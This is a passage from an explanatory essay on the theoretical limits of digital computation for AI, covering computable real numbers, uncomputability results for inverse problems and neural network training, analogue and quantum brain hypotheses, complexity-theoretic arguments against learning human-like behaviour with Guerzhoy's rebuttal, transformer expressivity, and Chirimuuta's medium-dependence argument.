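Digital machines can do much better than 16 digits, because a program can store a method for working out a number instead of the number itself. Turing developed this idea in 1936. In the modern version, a real number *x* is computable if some program can take any whole number *k* and produce a fraction *r*ₖ that satisfies

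|*r*ₖ − *x*| ≤ 2^(−*k*)

The square root of 2, for example, is about 1.41421. For *k* = 4 the error may be as large as 1/16, so 1.4 is close enough. For *k* = 10 the error may be no more than 1/1024, which 1.414 satisfies.

Every fraction is computable, and so are π and the square root of 2. Most real numbers are not, because there are far more real numbers than programs. This rarely causes trouble, since any number that people can calculate to as many digits as they like is computable.

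Programs can also do arithmetic with these numbers. To find *x* + *y* to within 2^(−*k*), a program computes each number to within half that error and adds the results. More generally, a function is computable if a program can find its value to any accuracy, including by determining how accurate the input must be. The limit on the error is essential, because an approximation without one could be far from the true value.

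### Testing for zero

Suppose a program receives a number only as a series of better and better approximations, and has to decide whether the number is exactly zero. If the first twenty approximations are all 0, the number must be within about a millionth of zero, but it could still be a ten-millionth. A program that answers "zero" at this point would also give that answer for a ten-millionth, where it is wrong, because the first twenty approximations can be the same. Waiting for more approximations only moves the problem to smaller numbers, and a program that waits forever never answers.

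The difficulty is one-sided. If the number is not zero, some approximation will eventually be accurate enough to prove it.

No program can tell whether an arbitrary computable number is zero, even when given the method for calculating it. Let *x* be 2^(−*n*) if the *n*th even number above 2 is the first exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and 0 if there is no exception. Anyone can work out *x* to within 2^(−1000) by checking a thousand even numbers, but *x* is zero if and only if the conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. Similarly, for any program, let *y* be 2^(−*n*) if the program stops at step *n*, and 0 if it runs forever. A general test for zero would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

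Any function that jumps causes a similar problem. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 at zero. No program can compute it for every number while keeping the error below some fixed limit smaller than 1.

A small tolerance avoids the problem. A carpenter might ask whether a gap is under 1 mm or over 0.9 mm, and accept either answer for a gap in between. A program can always answer this by finding the width to within 0.04 mm, then giving "under 1 mm" if the result is below 0.95 mm and "over 0.9 mm" otherwise.

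### Recovering a picture from measurements

The zero test may look like a logician's puzzle, but the same difficulty affects calculations of a kind that hospitals use. An inverse problem is the task of working back from measurements to whatever produced them. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, for example, takes measurements *y* of an unknown image *x*:

*y* = *Ax* + *e*

Here *A* is a grid of numbers describing how the scanner works, and *e* is noise. Scanning is slow, so there are usually fewer measurements than pixels, and many images would fit the measurements. A standard method called basis pursuit picks the image with the smallest total |*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ| among those for which *Ax* is within a distance ε of *y*. This favours simple images, in which most of the numbers are zero.

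Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) proved in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* that no program can do this reliably for every *A* and *y*. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1/4 and any fixed numbers of pixels and measurements, with more pixels than measurements, no computable function always comes within 1/4 of a correct solution. This is true even if *y* has a size of at most 1 and the size of *A* is limited. For the lasso, a related method that balances the fit against the total, the corresponding error is 1/8. The proof uses the weakest of the usual definitions of "computable", so the result also holds under the stricter ones.

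The smallest case, with one measurement and two unknowns, is equivalent to a shopping problem. A woman wants to buy 0.8 kg of rice as cheaply as possible. £1 buys *a*₁ kg at the corner shop and *a*₂ kg at the market, and she has to decide how much to spend at each. (In the notation above, *y* is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the cheapest acceptable purchase is 0.8 kg.) If either place is cheaper, even by a billionth of a penny, the only best plan is to buy all the rice there. If the prices are equal, she can divide her money however she likes.

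Suppose both prices are about £1 per kg. The best plan is then to spend £0.80 at one shop and nothing at the other. The two plans that fit this description are about 1.13 apart, so no plan is within 0.5 of both. A program that receives the prices as approximations can never be sure that they are equal, but it has to settle on a plan at some point. Whatever it chooses, a price difference too small for it to have noticed could make either shop the only right answer.

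Boche and colleagues prove the result even for programs that have a method for calculating the prices exactly as closely as they like. Applied to the rice, their proof goes as follows:

1. Make a list of problems in which the corner shop gives 2^(−*n*) kg more per pound than the market, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Make another list in which the market gives more by the same amounts. The prices in both lists get closer and closer to being equal, but the solutions in one list always stay more than some distance κ from those in the other.
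2. Whatever solution someone picks for equal prices, it is more than κ/2 from every solution in at least one of the lists. Suppose this is the corner shop's list.
3. For any program P, invent a problem in which the corner shop gives 2^(−*q*) kg more if P stops after *q* steps, and the prices are equal if P runs forever. A machine can work out the prices as accurately as needed by running P for long enough.
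4. Suppose a computable method always came within κ/8 of the correct solution. Its answer to P's problem would be more than κ/4 from its answer for equal prices if P stops, and less than κ/4 if P runs forever.
5. A machine could calculate this distance accurately enough to see which is the case, and would thereby solve the halting problem. So there is no such method.

The shopper who picks the wrong shop hardly loses any money, though. *Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) shows that this pattern is common. In several well-known kinds of problem, including choosing investments, no program can always find the best solution or even come close to it, but a program can calculate how good the best solution is. If only a good result matters, failing to find the best solution may do no harm.

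In a hospital the picture itself matters, so a large error in it is more worrying. But if two very different images fit the measurements almost equally well and have almost the same total, the measurements can't show which is right. An exact machine would choose the image with the very slightly smaller total, but there would be little reason to trust that choice without a better scan.

The theorem also holds for some sets of problems that are all well-conditioned, meaning that a small enough change in the input has only a small effect on the solution. Boche and colleagues construct one such set, and every computable method still has errors of at least 1/10 somewhere in it. This can happen because a program may not have a way to tell how accurate its input needs to be. If the shops' prices differ by a millionth, an error of a billionth doesn't change the best plan, but the program isn't given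 the required accuracy in advance.

The result also concerns a single program for every possible *A*. A program designed for one particular scanner may work perfectly well.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen had already found a similar barrier for neural networks. Researchers expected accurate networks for these inverse problems to exist, but the networks they trained were often unstable, so that a tiny change in the measurements could spoil the image. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen showed that for some classes of problem no training method works, even one that makes random choices. Boche and colleagues describe the result as showing that for any error, such as 0.001 or 0.0001, there are problems on which every algorithm fails to achieve that accuracy.

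A good network can exist without any way to compute it, because a network is only a list of weights, and a list can exist even if nobody can work out which list it is. Similarly, if one program prints only "yes" and another prints only "no", one of them prints the correct answer to whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody knows which.

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues extend the result to networks in general. For any training algorithm and any fixed number of examples, there is some network that the algorithm cannot reproduce exactly, whichever examples of the network's behaviour it receives. But if a small error is acceptable, an algorithm exists that can always match the original network's outputs on the training examples. With a limit on the size of the weights, the match extends to inputs close to those examples. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it shows that it is possible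 to learn something almost as good as a network that cannot be learned exactly.

### A machine with exact real numbers

In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale described an imaginary machine that stores a real number, with all its infinitely many digits, as a single item. In one step, this Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine can add or multiply two numbers, or determine whether they are exactly equal. Otherwise it follows a finite program, like an ordinary computer.

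Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) proved in *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* that a BSS machine can solve these inverse problems when all the quantities are real numbers. A single program works for every *A*, *y* and ε of a given size. It writes the condition that *Ax* is close to *y* as an inequality between polynomials, which are expressions built by adding and multiplying. The total of the absolute values is not a polynomial, so the program splits each unknown into a positive part and a negative part and adds up the parts. It then uses a method that goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski to find the smallest total for which the inequalities hold. This takes a finite number of additions, multiplications and exact comparisons.

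MRI data involve complex numbers, and calculating the size of a complex number requires a square root. A BSS machine has to compute square roots exactly, which it cannot do in general, so Boche and colleagues had to change the problem slightly to make it solvable. A Turing machine can compute square roots because, under its definition of computing, it only has to approximate them.

The BSS machine's advantage also depends on exact inputs. If it receives approximations, the barrier that Colbrook, Antun and Hansen found applies to it too. Boche and colleagues rightly reply that approximate inputs leave the machine's main strength unused. But a hospital scanner's measurements are approximate, so a BSS machine that processed them would lose its advantage.

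No BSS machine exists, and it is unclear whether anyone could build one. Boche and colleagues see some hope in neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of nerve cells. Some of these chips compute with continuously varying voltages, but Boche and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of noise still need evaluating.

### Rounding the problem instead

Another way to avoid the barrier is to replace exact real numbers with a finite set of values. A digital camera records the brightness of each pixel as one of, say, 256 levels. The number of possible photographs is therefore finite, though enormous, and a table could in principle list the right label for each one. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues use this argument to show that a digital machine can compute any way of sorting a finite set of inputs into classes. With exact real numbers, no program can sort inputs correctly if two of the classes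 come arbitrarily close.

Rounding also helps with training. If the weights and data are all whole numbers, or all have the same fixed number of decimal places, an algorithm can always find a network that exactly matches the original on the training examples. With suitably chosen examples, that network can match the original on every whole-number input.

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues warn that if no program can solve the original continuous problem, then no program can always tell whether the rounded version gives nearly the same answer. They also apply this more widely to AI systems that are supposed to ask for help when they can't solve a problem reliably. For some problems, no program can recognise every case in which its own answer is wrong. This limits what anyone certifying a medical device can guarantee. It is less of a reason to think that people have an advantage over machines, since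 people don't notice all their own mistakes either.

The positive result for finite inputs also applies to a robot's choice of action, because its cameras and microphones can produce only finitely many signals in a lifetime. Block's argument about lookup tables uses similar reasoning.

### Could a physical device use the extra power?

In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann described analogue neural networks that could compute things no Turing machine can. Their connection weights are exact real numbers, so a single weight can contain an unlimited amount of information. Suppose someone numbers all possible programs and makes a weight whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if program *n* eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. A network could solve the halting problem by looking up the answers in this weight. It would read the digits one at a time, repeatedly doubling the weight and removing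 the whole-number part.

An engineer could set such a weight only if they already knew the answers. Even if a weight had the right value by chance, reading it would take impossible precision. A voltage accurate to one part in a million gives only about 20 binary digits. Reading the thousandth digit would take an accuracy of about one part in 10^301.

*Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* (Date, Schuman and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simple model of a neuromorphic computer without such weights, in which connection strengths and neuron states are whole numbers. The paper proves that the model can compute everything a Turing machine can, given an unlimited supply of neurons. It can't compute anything more, because an ordinary computer can simulate it exactly. A chip that imitates the brain's design therefore does not automatically escape the limits of digital machines.

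Noise is an even bigger obstacle to Siegelmann's networks. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that quite general kinds of noise, however slight, reduce an analogue network to the power of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, like Turing's three-position wheel. This happens because noise makes states that are too similar indistinguishable. If a voltage can vary between 0 and 1 volt and the noise is about a thousandth of a volt, the device can reliably distinguish at most about a thousand levels. More components allow more combinations of levels, but the number is still finite.

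A laptop is also a finite automaton, strictly speaking, because its memory is limited. It can reliably hold far more distinct states than a small analogue circuit, and it is less affected by noise over long calculations. A digital chip reads a voltage slightly below "on" as "on" and restores it to its proper value, so small errors don't build up. An analogue device cannot do this so easily, because a slightly different voltage might be a valid signal.

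These results do not rule out every possible analogue machine. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) points out that analogue computing has no generally accepted mathematical model, as digital computing does. But anyone who claims that a device exceeds the Turing limit has to explain how it would keep its extra precision despite thermal noise and imperfect measurements, and nobody has done this convincingly.

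### Turing on the continuous brain

In 1950, Turing considered the objection that a digital computer cannot mimic the nervous system because the nervous system is continuous. He agreed that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine", and that a small error in the size of a nerve impulse could make a large difference to what happens next. But he thought this would not help the interrogator in his imitation game tell a digital computer from a continuous machine.

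Turing's example was a differential analyser, a machine of the time that solved equations with continuously turning shafts. If used to calculate π, it would give a slightly inaccurate result, and not always the same one. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The computer would not predict the analyser's result on a given occasion, but its results would look like the analyser's.

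Turing's reply is a good answer to the claim that continuity alone gives brains an advantage. It would fail if a brain could reliably use differences too fine for any digital machine to represent. That seems unlikely, given how often synapses fail to pass on a signal. A digital machine can also use as many digits as it needs, so it can represent a voltage far more finely than a neuron can control it.

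The theorems about inverse problems rule out a program that would get every case right to within a fixed error. They don't show that people can do better, and nobody has ever met that standard by thinking. Boche and colleagues say that human intelligence, if it is an algorithm, presumably would not meet their standard of reliability, because people have cognitive biases. They add that brains presumably give up accuracy to save energy and time.

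Digital machines already handle many continuous problems well. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the positions of atoms. To use the theorems to argue against general intelligence on digital hardware, someone would have to find a task that people do reliably but that depends on distinctions finer than any fixed number of digits can capture. Always telling which of two shops is cheaper, however small the difference, would be such a task if people could do it.

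## Problems that are computable but too costly to solve

If a couple is choosing guests from a hundred acquaintances, some of whom are feuding, a computer would take far longer than the age of the universe to try every possible guest list. Some cognitive scientists think creating a machine with human-like intelligence would also take an impractical amount of computation, and in 2024 they published what they described as a proof.

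### How fast the work grows

The table shows how long a computer that does a billion steps a second would take over problems of different sizes, if its method needs *n*², *n*³ or 2ⁿ steps. (A microsecond, or µs, is a millionth of a second.)

| Size of problem, *n* | *n*² steps | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 µs | 1 µs | 1 µs |
| 30 | 0.9 µs | 27 µs | 1 second |
| 60 | 3.6 µs | 216 µs | 37 years |
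| 100 | 10 µs | 1,000 µs | 40 trillion years |

The first two methods take polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The third takes exponential time. With a computer a thousand times as fast, the *n*³ method could handle a problem ten times as large in the same time, but the 2ⁿ method could handle only about ten more guests.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. This is a rough rule, since a method that needed *n*¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of size *n* would be useless, but the polynomial methods people find usually have small exponents.

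### NP-hardness

Suppose the couple ask whether they can invite at least 40 of their 60 acquaintances. A computer can quickly check a proposed list of 40 people because they make only 780 pairs, although finding such a list may be hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution like this. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

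One problem can often be translated into another. For example, colouring a map of 20 countries with three colours so that no neighbours match can be translated into choosing wedding guests so that no two of them are feuding. Each country becomes three guests, such as Red France, Green France and Blue France, who all feud with one another. Two guests also feud if they have the same colour and come from neighbouring countries. The couple can invite 20 guests without a feud if and only if the map can be coloured this way, so a fast way to choose the guests would also be a fast way to colour maps.

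Stephen Cook and Richard Karp showed in the early 1970s that many well-known problems, including the wedding problem, are NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

### Hard in the worst case

If P ≠ NP, no method can be both fast and right for every possible wedding. But the couple only need to solve the problem for their own wedding, which may be an easy case. If every feud is between someone on the bride's side and someone on the groom's, a known method quickly finds the longest guest list in which no two people are feuding, even for thousands of people.

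Large practical cases can be easy too. Finding the shortest tour through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a tour of 85,900 points in a chip-design problem and proved that none was shorter.

Protein folding may be another example. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in standard simplified models, but AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins within seconds. The forum post *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* suggests that natural proteins are unusually easy cases because evolution filtered out proteins that did not fold well.

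*10 quick takes about AGI*, another forum post, goes too far in saying that complexity theory tells us nothing practical about the limits of AI or of people because its results are mainly about fully general solutions. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on problems that also seem hard in typical cases, such as factoring a very large number made by multiplying two random primes. An NP-hardness result is a good reason to look more closely at which cases matter, but it doesn't show that those cases are hard.

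### The theorem about learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning and has much better conditions than any real engineer. She can collect examples of what people do in different situations, without errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program that behaves as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation, so such a program exists, and that it may run quickly.

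In the formal version, a string of *n* bits describes each situation *s*, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia receives samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, and a limit *K* on the length of her program. With a probability of at least δ(*n*), she must find a program *A* that satisfies

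Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the chance of producing a human-like behaviour by guessing. If there are 1,000 possible replies to a question and a person might give any of three, that chance is 0.3%. The margin ε(*n*) and the success rate δ(*n*) can both be tiny, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, a program that gave a human-like reply 0.31% of the time would meet the requirement.

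Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this problem is intractable, although it looks very easy. Their proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random samples, each consisting of a string of *n* bits and a one-bit label, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always predicts the label correctly, or no short program does more than minutely better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different.

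The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method M can do what Dr Ingenia wants.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run M on the samples several times, test each program it produces on new samples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will probably have found one that clearly beats a coin toss. If no program can beat a coin toss, M cannot have found one that does.
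5. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, M cannot exist.

The last step assumes that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but most computer scientists believe it too.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. They say that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may seem human in casual use but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They don't think engineers could get round this by building language, reasoning and perception separately, because if the parts and the way of combining them were all tractable, the whole would be too.

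### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof is about the wrong problem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that D has two meanings. When the paper he criticises introduces Dr Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. Step 2 relies on the second meaning, because the strings and labels in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem needn't have anything to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail on them completely.

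Guerzhoy says that if the proof worked, it would also show that no program could learn to classify the ImageNet photographs, since the mathematics would be the same with "labels for photographs" in place of "human behaviour". AlexNet learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

The proof does show that no fast method can learn everything. This is not surprising. For example, a program could scramble each string with a cryptographic function designed to make the output unpredictable, and no learner could work out the pattern from examples. People don't choose what to say in conversation this way, so the example doesn't show that human conversation is just as hard to learn.

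Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A learning method can use this structure, much as AlexNet's design used the fact that an edge looks similar wherever it is in a photograph. Guerzhoy compares the theorem to declaring one particular logic puzzle intractable because logic puzzles in general are NP-hard, when that puzzle might be of a type that a computer can solve quickly.

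Van Rooij and colleagues think their result must underestimate the difficulty of the real problem, because they gave Dr Ingenia such good conditions. But they also asked her to cope with every distribution, which makes the problem much harder. Restricting D to distributions that a computer can sample from quickly helps little, since it still allows ones that are mostly gibberish.

To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Another approach would be to look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms with pencil and paper, and the results of some algorithms are very hard to predict from examples. But they would leave their intermediate steps on the paper, and a learner could study those too. Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether human behaviour is learnable.

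His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. Van Rooij and her colleagues do not seem to have published an answer. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, repeats the objection and credits them with stating their argument precisely enough for others to find the flaw.

Even the difficulty of learning from arbitrary data depends on unproved assumptions. One relevant problem is to find the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. Hirahara and Nanashima show that if computers could solve this problem quickly on average, one fast method could learn to predict the output of any fast random process. That method would be similar to the one AIXI uses for prediction, but practical. Most experts doubt that the problem is so easy, but nobody has proved that it is hard.

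### Would the theorem rule out children?

The theorem is not specific to digital hardware. If learning to behave like a person from examples were intractable, it would be intractable for children too, yet they manage it in a few years.

A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution gave children brains suited to learning language and understanding other people, so they have much less left to learn. This is true, but evolution is also a physical process, and it had to produce those brains. Guerzhoy argues that if producing human-level ability were intractable for every physical process, then either P = NP or people exist through exponentially unlikely luck. He considers it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck.

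Defenders of the theorem have a better reply. Evolution was not trying to match a predetermined distribution of behaviour. It kept whatever survived, and humans were one of the results. Finding some intelligent creature could be much easier than finding one that behaves like a given species, so the theorem could be right about the difficulty of copying people even though people evolved. But AI developers can make the same argument. A machine that ran a school very differently from a human head teacher would still be generally intelligent.

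*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* shows that the general task of choosing a rational action in any situation includes intractable cases. People can't be solving all of those either, so presumably they deal with easier cases, settle for something good enough, or get it wrong.

### The same limit in any material

A tractability limit of this kind applies to any medium, including digital hardware. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps needs them whether it runs in silicon, in neurons or on paper. The philosopher Chirimuuta notes in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that complexity results give the resources an algorithm needs in any medium, though a faster medium can keep an inefficient algorithm usable for larger inputs. She thinks the brain's material affects how efficiently it runs, which is a different argument.

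The theorem is compatible with a digital machine that has general intelligence. It assumes that a suitable program exists and allows that program to run quickly. The supposed difficulty is finding the program from examples of behaviour. If engineers got it another way, perhaps by copying a brain, an ordinary computer could run it.

### Quantum computers

The main exception would be a brain that uses quantum physics to take fewer steps. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Describing 50 qubits can take about 10^15 numbers, so simulating them on an ordinary computer soon becomes difficult as their number grows. But measuring the qubits gives only one result, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and read off the right one. The program has to make the wrong answers cancel out first, and people know how to do this for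 only some problems.

One such problem is factoring large numbers. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that does this in polynomial time, which no known method for ordinary computers can do. Quantum computers should also be much faster than ordinary ones at simulating molecules.

The gain is smaller for a plain search. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, and other researchers proved that no quantum method can do much better if it can only test possibilities. For the wedding with 60 acquaintances, this would cut the search from 10^18 steps to about 10^9. But with 120 acquaintances, the quantum search would take about 10^18 steps. Researchers do not expect quantum computers to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

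So a quantum brain could have a large advantage over a digital machine only on problems whose structure a quantum algorithm can exploit. People are bad at the known problems of this kind. For example, nobody can factor a 300-digit number in their head. Some everyday ability may depend on an undiscovered quantum method, but there is no particular sign that any does.

### Is the brain a quantum computer?

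Penrose and Hameroff expect superpositions in microtubules, the protein tubes inside neurons. These superpositions might make a brain faster even without the non-computable physics that Penrose proposes, but they would help only until contact with surrounding molecules destroyed them. This process, called decoherence, is why many quantum computers work at temperatures close to absolute zero.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long superpositions in the brain could last. When a neuron fires, about a million ions end up in different places than if it had not fired. Collisions and electrical forces would destroy a superposition of firing and not firing in about 10^−20 seconds. For microtubules, he estimated about 10^−13 seconds. A nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second, which is ten billion times as long as the microtubule estimate.

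Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had assumed that a disturbance travelling along the tube was in two well-separated places at once, whereas the Penrose-Hameroff theory involves much smaller differences in the shape of proteins. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superpositions would last between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds. They suggested that ordered water and a layer of charged particles around the tubes might protect the superpositions for longer, perhaps long enough to affect nerve signals.

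The correction about distance is fair, since Tegmark's estimate depends strongly on distance. But even the corrected times are shorter than a nerve impulse, and no one had measured the suggested extra protection in a living neuron.

Later experiments have made microtubules more interesting but have not settled the matter. In 2023 researchers reported that energy from ultraviolet light travelled further along microtubules than a standard theory predicted, and that two anaesthetics reduced the distance. In 2024 another group found that microtubules at room temperature gave off ultraviolet light more efficiently than their separate proteins. This fits a prediction of superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together. Neither experiment came close to showing that microtubules compute. The effects involve light that the experimenters supplied, and last a tiny fraction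 of the time a neuron takes to fire.

An experiment on rats in the same year is more directly about the brain. Rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. Supporters of the quantum theory had predicted something like this. But microtubules also help the cell move supplies and keep its shape, so the drug could have caused the delay without any superpositions.

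None of these experiments showed neurons using a superposition to compute anything, let alone to compute it faster than a digital machine could. If a future experiment did, brains might be able to solve some problems that digital hardware would take too long to solve. Engineers would then probably try to build that ability into a quantum computer.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Some proofs show that today's AI models cannot do certain simple things, and people sometimes mistake these limits for limits of the hardware. Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a transformer passes the text so far through a series of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, which suits graphics chips very well, but the number of layers is the same whether the text has ten words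 or ten thousand.

Long chains of dependent steps are difficult for a transformer that has to answer immediately. Suppose a conjuror hides a ball under one of five cups and repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order. The transformer can manage a short series of swaps, but a long enough one will probably exceed what its layers can do.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in 2023. They proved that, in one pass, a transformer with realistic limits on the precision of its numbers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ consists of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. Most computer scientists think the cup problem is outside TC⁰, though this too is unproved.

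The remedy is to let the model write down its intermediate steps. After each swap it can write "the ball is under cup 4", and the next pass can start from there. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much this helps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, writing them down helps very little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, slightly modified transformers can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, including one that tracks the ball under the five cups. With a polynomial number of steps, they can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

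A transformer may still fail to learn which steps to write. Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they imply, and finds that a surprising number concern what a model can learn, even when they seem to be about what it could ever represent. The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots", for instance, suggests that they resemble simple programs that predict each word from the last few. Such a program cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length because it cannot look back far enough, but a transformer that writes out the carrying can, in principle, without a new chip.

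## Whether intelligence depends on the material of the brain

The number of steps in a calculation does not depend on the material that carries it out, but the resources each step requires do. Chirimuuta argues that living cells process information so efficiently, and in ways so particular to them, that digital hardware could not feasibly reproduce what the brain does. If she is right, a digital machine with human-like general intelligence is logically possible, but resource limits put it out of reach.

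### Medium independence

The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term "medium independence" in 1985. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, recounts Haugeland's example of two people playing chess from opposite penthouses, with 32 radio-controlled helicopters as the pieces and 64 rooftops as the squares. This is still chess, because the rules concern only which piece is on which square. Billiards does depend on its medium, because the size of the balls and the feel of the table are part of the game. Haugeland suggested that minds might be like chess, in which case brain cells and electronic circuits could be two media for the same kind of system.

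Piccinini distinguishes medium independence from the weaker idea that there are several ways to do a job. There are many kinds of corkscrew, but every one has to be rigid enough to pull out a cork. Digital computation is medium independent because it needs only physical states that the machine can tell apart, such as voltages, positions of beads on a wire or holes in a card. Digestion is at the other extreme because it consists of chemical reactions between particular molecules.

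In Piccinini's view, the brain's computations are medium independent too. Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes, and he argues that what matters about the spikes is their rate and timing, which a silicon circuit could reproduce. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) objects that nobody has shown that spikes do all the work. Neurotransmitters, the chemicals that neurons release to signal to one another, may carry part of the computation. If they do, there are three possible conclusions:

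- some of the brain's mental operations are not computations
- the brain does not do the kind of computation that existing mathematical theories describe
- some computations depend on their medium after all

The philosopher Corey Maley had already defended the last of these for analogue machines. In a differential analyser, the machine with turning shafts that Turing discussed, the rotation of a part stands for a number. Maley argues that the size, shape and position of the parts therefore belong to the computation. But the material need not matter much even in this machine. As Chirimuuta points out, a rigid plastic disc would work as well as a metal one.

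### Chirimuuta's two conditions

Chirimuuta thinks philosophers have spent too long on what is possible in principle. Charles Babbage designed a computer made of cogs in the nineteenth century, and in principle such a machine could run Microsoft Word. In practice nobody could build one big enough and fast enough. She therefore calls a system's function practically medium independent if and only if it meets two conditions:

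1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything that researchers have found the system can do.

Silicon and living cells are fundamentally different materials in this sense. "Feasibly" means within the laws of nature and with resources people could reasonably expect to have, excluding speculative inventions. For the brain, she counts only cognitive functions, so a machine would not have to maintain cell membranes.

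Ordinary digital computers meet both conditions. An engineer could build one from a different class of materials, though it might be less efficient. A description of a computer's program and states covers everything it computes.

No model of the brain has so far been both practical to simulate and detailed enough to account for everything the brain does. Artificial neural networks run on ordinary chips, but they leave out the brain's chemistry, and Chirimuuta notes that they learn at very different rates from animals. A model that included the chemistry might account for everything the brain does, but simulating it would take far too much computation. She thinks a model with an intermediate level of detail is unlikely to meet both requirements.

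### The resource argument

Her reason for thinking so comes from evolution.

1. Brains are expensive to build and run, so evolution was under strong pressure to save energy and materials.
2. The cheapest way to process information is to exploit as many physical properties of the available material as possible.
3. A system that does this depends on the details of its material, so nobody could feasibly reproduce all its functions in a fundamentally different one.
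4. The brain is therefore practically medium dependent.
5. Human-like general intelligence on digital hardware is therefore not feasible.

To illustrate the second step, Chirimuuta imagines sending signals with a person's forearm. A digital code might use two positions, up and down, which gives one bit per arm. If the receiver could tell 16 angles apart, the same arm would give four bits, but this code would be harder to transfer to, say, a flag on a windy day.

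In *the case against medium independence*, Chirimuuta (2024) compares two ways of sending messages with a flock of sheep on a hillside. One is to build paths with electric fences so that the sheep can stand only where the code allows. This works equally well with goats, but somebody has to pay for the fences and electricity. The other is to let the sheep wander and gradually develop a code that fits how they already move. This is cheaper and conveys more, but it depends on the terrain, the weather and how hungry the sheep are, and the code would not work with goats.

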